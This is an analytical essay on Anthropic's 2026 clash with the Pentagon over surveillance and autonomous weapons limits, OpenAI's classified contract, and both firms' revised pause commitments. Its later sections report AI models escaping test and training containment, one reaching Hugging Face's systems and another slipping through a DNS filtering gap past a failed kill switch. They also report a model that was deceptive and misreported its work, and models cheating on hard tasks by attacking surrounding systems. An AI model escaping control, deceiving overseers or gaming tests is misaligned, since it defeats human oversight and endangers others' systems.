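Two months before Google signed its classified contract, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon almost the same terms. The government responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to national security. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon the same day, and said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic plus a third. Anthropic and the government were still in court in November 2026.

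### The contract Anthropic already had

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the relationship, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

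For a long time, the Pentagon seems not to have minded Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for its staff. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

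Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each. He thought that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democracy and that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models weren't reliable enough, though he said such weapons might one day "prove critical" to national defence.

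The limit on weapons would presumably lapse once models were reliable and proper safeguards existed, so it is not quite a red line. Amodei didn't say what test the models would have to pass or who would judge it. If the Pentagon comes back in two years with impressive test results, Anthropic will have to settle both questions during a negotiation.

### The deadline

On 24 February 2026 Amodei met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

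If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Congress created that power to let the Pentagon exclude suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

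Anthropic refused on the Thursday. It said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on its two concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, as he had several times in private.

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

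Negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation letter, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote.

### Two courts

The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
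|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation and the wider bans |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | The judges refused to pause the second designation but sped up the case |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | The judges upheld the second designation by 2–1 |
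| 13 October | Appeals court, Washington | Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court |

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and so violated the company's right to free speech. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after newspapers had reported on the dispute. The government had also given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting.

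Lin also found that Anthropic didn't fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, the government's lawyers argued instead that the company might hide something in a future version. Lin noted that officials were meanwhile discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, for sensitive work.

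Michael had written the risk assessment himself while negotiating the contract, which made him a poor choice to judge whether a stubborn supplier was a security threat. Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

The majority in Washington gave the government much more latitude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court held that it was Hegseth's job to balance the risks of a new technology. Judge Neomi Rao agreed with Katsas, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

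The fear has some basis, because nobody can inspect a model and be certain how it will behave. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this way than any other model. The difference was that officials didn't trust Anthropic, and they gave its public statements as a main reason.

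Other developers have a stake in which court is right about why the government acted. Lin thought the government hadn't shown that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. The Washington majority apparently thought the refusal itself was the reason, judging by the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). If the majority is right, a company with a red line risks more than the contract when it turns down the Pentagon. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes this point in its request for a rehearing.

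The full court had not announced by late November whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Lin's judgement blocks the broader bans, including Hegseth's order that military contractors have no dealings with Anthropic.

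### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, made the argument more carefully in a brief to the Washington court. It argued that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to fight wars, and that a supplier that can withhold vital technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

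This argument has a lot of merit. Nobody elected Amodei, and a general can't be expected to ask a company's permission in the middle of a battle. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders proposed something close to that at a meeting in December 2025, suggesting that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, Anthropic's attempt to be flexible gave the government its best example of a veto. The Pentagon can plan around a fixed limit it knows about before signing, whereas case-by-case exceptions would put the company in the chain of command.

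Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He claimed only that a company may decide what it sells. Nobody in Lin's court disputed that the Pentagon could still buy from another company.

This seems a good answer while several companies sell models of similar quality. It would be weaker if one company were far ahead of the rest, because that company's refusal would come close to deciding what the military could do. The government's argument also justifies switching suppliers better than it justifies punishing the old one. If the Pentagon wants no conditions on its software, it can stop buying Claude without forbidding a company that makes military boots from using it for payroll.

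The government also says the law already sets the limits. But the Pentagon writes some of the relevant rules itself, including its main directive on autonomous weapons, and its own lawyers interpret them, often in secret. "All lawful uses" therefore gives the department considerable control over what it may do, while leaving some decisions to Congress. If the law on buying data is out of date, the best solution is surely for Congress to fix it. Until it does, either the Pentagon or its suppliers will decide whether to use AI on that data.

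### OpenAI's path to the same customer

OpenAI started with a much broader limit than Anthropic's. Until January 2024 its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. On 10 January it published a new version without that phrase, and The Intercept reported the change two days later. The new policy still banned using the service to develop or use weapons or to injure people. OpenAI said it wanted a clearer policy, and that the old ban had seemed to rule out worthwhile projects such as cybersecurity work with the Pentagon and preventing suicide among veterans.

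That December, OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve defences against drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes, including some for "warfighting". On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work, a complete reversal of its 2023 policy.

OpenAI said it had earlier stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready. It presented the deal partly as an attempt to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It asked the government to offer its competitors the same terms and said it opposed Anthropic's designation.

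### Comparing the wording

OpenAI published part of its contract on 28 February and added an amendment on 2 March. For Anthropic, this comparison relies on the court's account of the company's usage policy and on Amodei's statement.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses that its Pentagon usage policy allows | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and safety protocols |
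| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where it is legal | No intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including with data the government has bought |
| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate red line | Not where the same rules require a human to approve the decision |
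| Intelligence agencies | Allowed, including foreign intelligence and counterintelligence | The Pentagon's own intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, need a new agreement |
| Checking compliance | Cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude | Runs the model in the cloud with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI announced a red line of "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", but its Pentagon contract forbids this only where another rule already requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. If no rule requires a human to control a particular weapon, this contract clause doesn't stop OpenAI's model from directing it.

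OpenAI denies that the Pentagon could loosen this limit by changing its own policy. It says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". That would close the loophole, but the published wording doesn't clearly tie the limit to current policy. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing weapons, while the clause on human control just mentions law, regulation and "Department policy". The wording that ties the limit to current policy may be in a part of the contract that OpenAI hasn't published.

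OpenAI also argues that its model stays in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is a decent practical safeguard, since a drone that depends on a data centre is useless when someone jams its signal. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets and send them to weapons that have a working connection.

The original surveillance clause was even weaker. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which suggests that monitoring with some constraints was acceptable, and it didn't mention data that the government buys. Amodei had raised that problem two days earlier. OpenAI's amendment, made after the deal was announced, names commercially acquired data and prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans.

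This is a real improvement, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for an operation aimed at foreigners that incidentally collects a lot of information about Americans. The amendment also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as permitting whatever the law permits, although the next sentence makes that reading harder to defend. Charlie Bullock's warning about OpenAI's unpublished terms applies here too.

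OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim has some merit on enforcement. The monitoring on Anthropic's government models gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the system can't block anything. Anthropic therefore couldn't know whether the Pentagon was following its rule, even though the rule was clear. OpenAI's rule has more exceptions, but the company is much more likely to notice a breach, and it says it could then end the contract. A developer would want both Anthropic's wording and OpenAI's access, but as far as outsiders know, the Pentagon hasn't agreed to that with either company.

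### Was Anthropic's position already a concession?

Some critics think Anthropic gets too much credit. When it took its stand, it was already helping with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and it had offered to give up most of its remaining restrictions. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy". Anthropic was also doing classified work, which the Google employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai wanted Google to refuse altogether.

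Anthropic's earlier policy also supports the critics. When it first announced exceptions for government agencies, in June 2024, it said its restrictions on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations would remain. Within two years its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. Perhaps Anthropic never considered an authorised military operation "malicious", but a reader of the 2024 announcement would probably not have expected the Pentagon policy to allow such operations.

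Anthropic's limit on surveillance also protects mainly Americans. It does nothing for someone in Lagos, although AI can assemble a picture of their life just as easily. People abroad won't be reassured by the reasons for the limit, which are that Amodei was concerned with what a government might do to its own citizens, and that democracies have long given their spies more freedom abroad than at home.

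Anthropic's defenders can reply that it never claimed to oppose military work. Its stated purpose in working with the Pentagon was to help democracies defend themselves, and it hadn't drifted very far from that baseline. This seems a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't show that the baseline was a good one.

### Why this line held

Anthropic kept two restrictions under heavy pressure, while OpenAI dropped its military ban in 2024 without any public threat from the government. People have offered several explanations for the difference: Anthropic's limits were already in a contract, they were narrow, they were public, the company had different leaders and owners, or it could afford to refuse.

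The most useful comparison is between the two restrictions Anthropic kept and the ones it agreed to drop. All of them were in the same usage policy, and the same leaders and owners were dealing with the same customer at the same time. So the contract, the leadership and the company's finances can't explain why Anthropic kept these two and dropped the others. It may have kept them because they were narrow, or because it cared about them most. These explanations are difficult to separate, because a company that gives up whatever it minds losing least will always end up defending something narrow that it cares about.

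Anthropic was already defending the two limits in private talks by early December, before newspapers covered the dispute, so publicity doesn't explain its original refusal. Publicity may have made it harder to back down later, because giving in the day after Amodei announced that he could not "in good conscience" agree would have been humiliating. But Google removed its ban on weapons even though that ban was also public.

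The Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, less than 1% of its revenue, which was running at about $14 billion a year. Being able to afford that loss probably made it easier to refuse. But three days before the deadline, Hegseth had threatened to cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon's partners, so the company must have known that refusing might cost it far more than the contract. It later told the court that the full set of bans could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

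The effects of leadership and ownership are harder to assess. OpenAI announced similar red lines that same week and accepted "all lawful purposes", so narrow, public limits weren't enough to produce a refusal. The companies differed in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered. Anthropic had a trust that chose some of its directors, leaders who had founded the company over safety concerns, and an existing contract to defend, while OpenAI was negotiating its first classified deal. Good leadership can't fully explain Anthropic's refusal, because the same leaders dropped the company's promise to pause development that month.

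Anthropic may also have come closer to changing its limits than the public statements suggest. Michael thought on 4 March that a deal was near, and Amodei had just sent him another draft. If they had signed it, Anthropic's limits might have been more like OpenAI's.

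## Promises to pause when a model becomes too dangerous

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its safety policy that dropped its promise to stop developing any model it couldn't make safe. That same day, Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline over surveillance and weapons, and Anthropic soon refused the Pentagon. OpenAI's policy still included a similar promise, and that summer OpenAI built a model that might be dangerous enough for the promise to apply.

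### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, setting out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Its central promise, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic later summarized this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic described the lower levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

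The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the revisions that followed. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the promise to pause but loosened many of the rules around it. It required full tests every six months instead of every three. It stopped using tests chosen in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from a danger level. If a model could copy itself and survive on its own, Anthropic would test it further instead of automatically applying stricter safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

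Some of these changes followed lapses. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that in one area it hadn't designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy required. It judged the risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track whether it followed them.

In March 2025 Anthropic added thresholds but dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the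 standard in the same month it first switched on ASL-3 protections, which looks bad.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and none of the changes altered the promise to pause. It also publishes every old version of the policy, which most companies don't do. But the changelog compares each version only with the one before, so anyone who wants to know how far the policy has moved since 2023 has to work it out themselves.

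### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's earlier policy required it to bring the risk from its models down to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this requirement. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

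Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The thresholds were vaguer than it had expected, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed one. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. The safeguards for the highest levels might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. As an example, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

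Anthropic pointed out that it could have technically kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so weakly that it would always comply. It deserves some credit for not doing that. Weakening the definitions does more damage than openly withdrawing a promise, because nobody notices.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a requirement to publish a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grade its own progress. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether its models' benefits justify their risks. The new policy is more open, but it swaps a limit for a weighing of pros and cons, as Google did with its weapons ban in 2025.

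The chief executive and another senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approve each Risk Report and decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger because rivals are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. This gives the trustees a veto over the excuse that people will most want to use under the policy, though they had no veto over the rewriting of the policy itself. For the most capable models, if Anthropic removes important information from the public report, it must also show the full version to an outside reviewer, who can publish criticisms but can't stop Anthropic from going ahead.

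### When Anthropic would still pause

The two promises to delay in Version 3.0 apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

Anthropic will delay if it has or is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It can resume once it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or once it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. It can then resume once its measures have caught up.

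Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and expects two competitors, one careful and one careless, to match it within four months. Its promises to delay wouldn't apply, because they cover only cases where it has a clear lead or its competitors are all careful. This kind of close race is the most likely situation and the one that worries people most. Amodei wrote in November that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

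Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is better than saying nothing, but nobody could ever show that Anthropic had failed to strongly consider a pause. Another April revision let the trust request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

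The July version also changed what counts as highly capable. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or if automation has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods make training nine times as effective each year. Doubling that pace would fit two years' progress into one, making training 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in a year.

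The baseline also matters here. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of three a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at nine. AI has then doubled the pace, since two years at the slower rate would also yield a factor of nine (3 × 3). Under version 3.4 this doesn't count, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend isn't the runaway acceleration it wants to catch. That's defensible, but it means AI could do much of the work of building its successors without triggering the strictest part of the policy.

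### Is it pointless to pause alone?

The main argument for version 3.0 is that the total risk from all developers is what matters. If one company paused to build safeguards while the rest carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up more dangerous than if that company had kept going.

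Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 5% chance, independently. If both companies go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 6.9%. If the careful company pauses, that chance falls to 5%, so the pause does harm only if it pushes the rival's risk above 6.9%. But if the careful company's model has just a 0.1% chance, the total with both companies is about 5.1%, and even a small increase in the rival's risk would make pausing a mistake.

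The argument is strongest for a company whose model is fairly safe. Anthropic's old promise applied when the company couldn't make its model safe, which is when its own contribution to the risk would be largest. A defender of the argument could reply that a rival will soon build an equally dangerous model anyway, so a pause would delay the danger by only a few months. That may be true, but a few months might be enough to fix something.

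Every developer can make the same argument. If each keeps going because the others would, they all keep going, even if every one of them would rather stop. Anthropic recognises this, and its promise to match careful competitors is a sensible attempt to avoid it. But the promise applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful, so one reckless company would release Anthropic from it.

Amodei's own theory of how companies influence each other suggests that a pause by one company might not be pointless. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this works for other kinds of caution, it might also work for pausing.

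Amodei nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it's possible to build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that things will go well if everyone does their job.

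The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. If that's right, a short pause by one company achieves little beyond sending a signal. The disagreement depends mostly on how hard the safety problem is, which nobody knows.

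### Learning or drift?

Critics say Anthropic broke its promise after gaining goodwill and recruits from it. Karnofsky, who worked on the new policy, expected people to be upset about the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". But he also notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy in earlier versions, and had specifically warned in them that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones.

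This is a decent answer to the charge of bad faith. Whether Anthropic had learned something or merely drifted depends on what had changed since 2023, and some of the reasons it gave are more convincing than others.

Anthropic foresaw competition, since it named competitors' behaviour as a reason for revising the policy. But it also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first RSP, and it concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses while reckless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic dropped the promise because of what it expected its competitors to do.

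The vague thresholds are a better example of learning. Nobody in 2023 knew how hard it would be to tell whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and Anthropic would probably have accepted new thresholds when it wrote the first policy. But a vague threshold is a reason to rewrite it or to act early, as Anthropic did in May 2025, and it isn't obviously a reason to remove the pause. Anthropic was also disappointed by how slowly governments moved, because it had hoped they would help with the hardest safeguards. Under the old policy, though, a company that couldn't build the safeguards was supposed to stop, and a company is more likely to be in that position without government help.

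The timing also counts against Anthropic. Two weeks before the rewrite, it said its latest model hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write a detailed case about the model's misalignment risks. Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway, so it wasn't avoiding that duty. But harder thresholds were getting closer, and the people who proposed the change ran a company that stood to make a lot of money by not stopping at them.

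Anthropic seems to have learned something real about thresholds but used that lesson to justify a larger change than it supports. Dropping the promise to pause on its own looks more like giving in to predictable pressure than applying the lesson. Still, Anthropic said plainly what it was removing and did so before it had to pause, whereas Google did less when it dropped its ban on weapons.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

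OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The 2025 version has two capability thresholds. A "High" model needs strong safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model needs them during development as well. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

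The framework also has a clause that allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause is much more demanding than a general right to keep up with competitors, although OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

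For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. These conditions are fairly concrete, but the promised halt is vaguer because OpenAI itself decides when its safeguards are good enough for the halt to end.

### Astra, July to September 2026

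In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the breach, the company immediately stopped running its leading models in any research work where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then let that work resume piece by piece as it improved security.

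On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, was Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the slowdown would last until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

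OpenAI deserves credit for acting without waiting for proof. But it didn't stop all work on Astra. It let training and tests continue wherever they met the new controls, which fits the framework if those controls were good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI announced the controls within a day of reaching its conclusion, and nobody outside the company had to agree that they were sufficient.

On 18 August OpenAI revealed a broader pause. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

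OpenAI's explanations of the two-week pause aren't entirely consistent. In August it cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI said it had paused the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its systems. Neither statement gives exact dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the pause began before or after the warning about Astra.

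OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, where it had never placed a model before. In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

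The framework called for OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level, but it never promised that a Critical model would stay unreleased. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that it had reached that level. The company had spent several weeks on safeguards, and at first it limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In effect, the threshold determined what precautions OpenAI had to take to go ahead.

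It's hard to say whether OpenAI did enough. In a test that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for other safeguards to catch. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what result was good enough.

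### A second escape and a cancelled launch

On 20 September an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment and reached a public chatbot by exploiting a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later. The kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

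OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, this time until 1 October, and said it would never restart the run in which the escape happened. It judged the escape less serious than earlier incidents. The model had misbehaved and the company's defences had a flaw, but no capability threshold required the pause, because the model hadn't gained any new capability on OpenAI's list.

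At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its instructions and describing its work honestly. This is probably the best example in the episode of a company giving up something valuable because of a test. But the test concerned the model's behavior, and public accounts don't connect the decision with the Critical threshold.

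OpenAI had meanwhile decided to rewrite the framework. In August it said it needed to go beyond the existing one, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to document the safety of every leading reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would write a *safety case*, the kind of structured argument from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

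OpenAI's rewrite looks more like learning than Anthropic's does, because OpenAI had discovered that a model could do serious damage during training, before its release, and the proposed rules would add work for the company. But a safety argument is easier to bend than a threshold. If the people who want to continue the run also write and approve the safety case, they may persuade themselves that continuing is safe.

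### What the companies said in November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's practical responses to the failures of July and September. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews each model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Most of these measures contain a dangerous model so that work can continue.

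Twelve days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls this "very substantial" in such a close race and says that no incident or suspected incident caused it. He didn't say that either of the RSP's promises to delay applied. Anthropic therefore chose a short pause without being obliged to, nine months after arguing that a lone pause could make the world less safe.

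Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and training can use whatever the researchers have discovered by the time it starts.

Lifland is more impressed by another of Amodei's announcements. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help build more capable ones. If Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second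 by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are very uncertain, but the comparison makes sense because short waits add up when they apply to every model, unlike a one-time delay.

The six weeks could still be useful. Anthropic said it wanted the time to work on security and alignment, and better protection against theft could matter a lot even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day.

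### Did thresholds or incidents cause the pauses?

| 2026 | What the company did | What prompted it | Did a capability threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stopped research work in which models could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | No |
| August | OpenAI paused Astra work that missed new security controls | Tests of Astra's hacking ability | Yes, if Astra was Critical |
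| Announced in August | OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The break-in, and perhaps the Astra results | Only in part, since it covered other models too |
| September | OpenAI released Astra with safeguards | Its judgement that the safeguards were good enough | It required the safeguards |
| September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | A model's escape | No |
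| September | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of honesty and staying within instructions | Apparently not |
| November | Anthropic delayed its next model | A decision to raise its standards | No |

Incidents caused most of the pauses. OpenAI paused work after the Hugging Face break-in and again after the September escape, and neither pause required a threshold. The Astra warning also led to a pause, but it was narrower and came when the company was already alarmed. If Astra had reached the same level in a month without incidents, OpenAI might have tightened its security without stopping any training. OpenAI did roughly that in June 2025, when its models approached the High level in biology, and so did Anthropic when it activated ASL-3.

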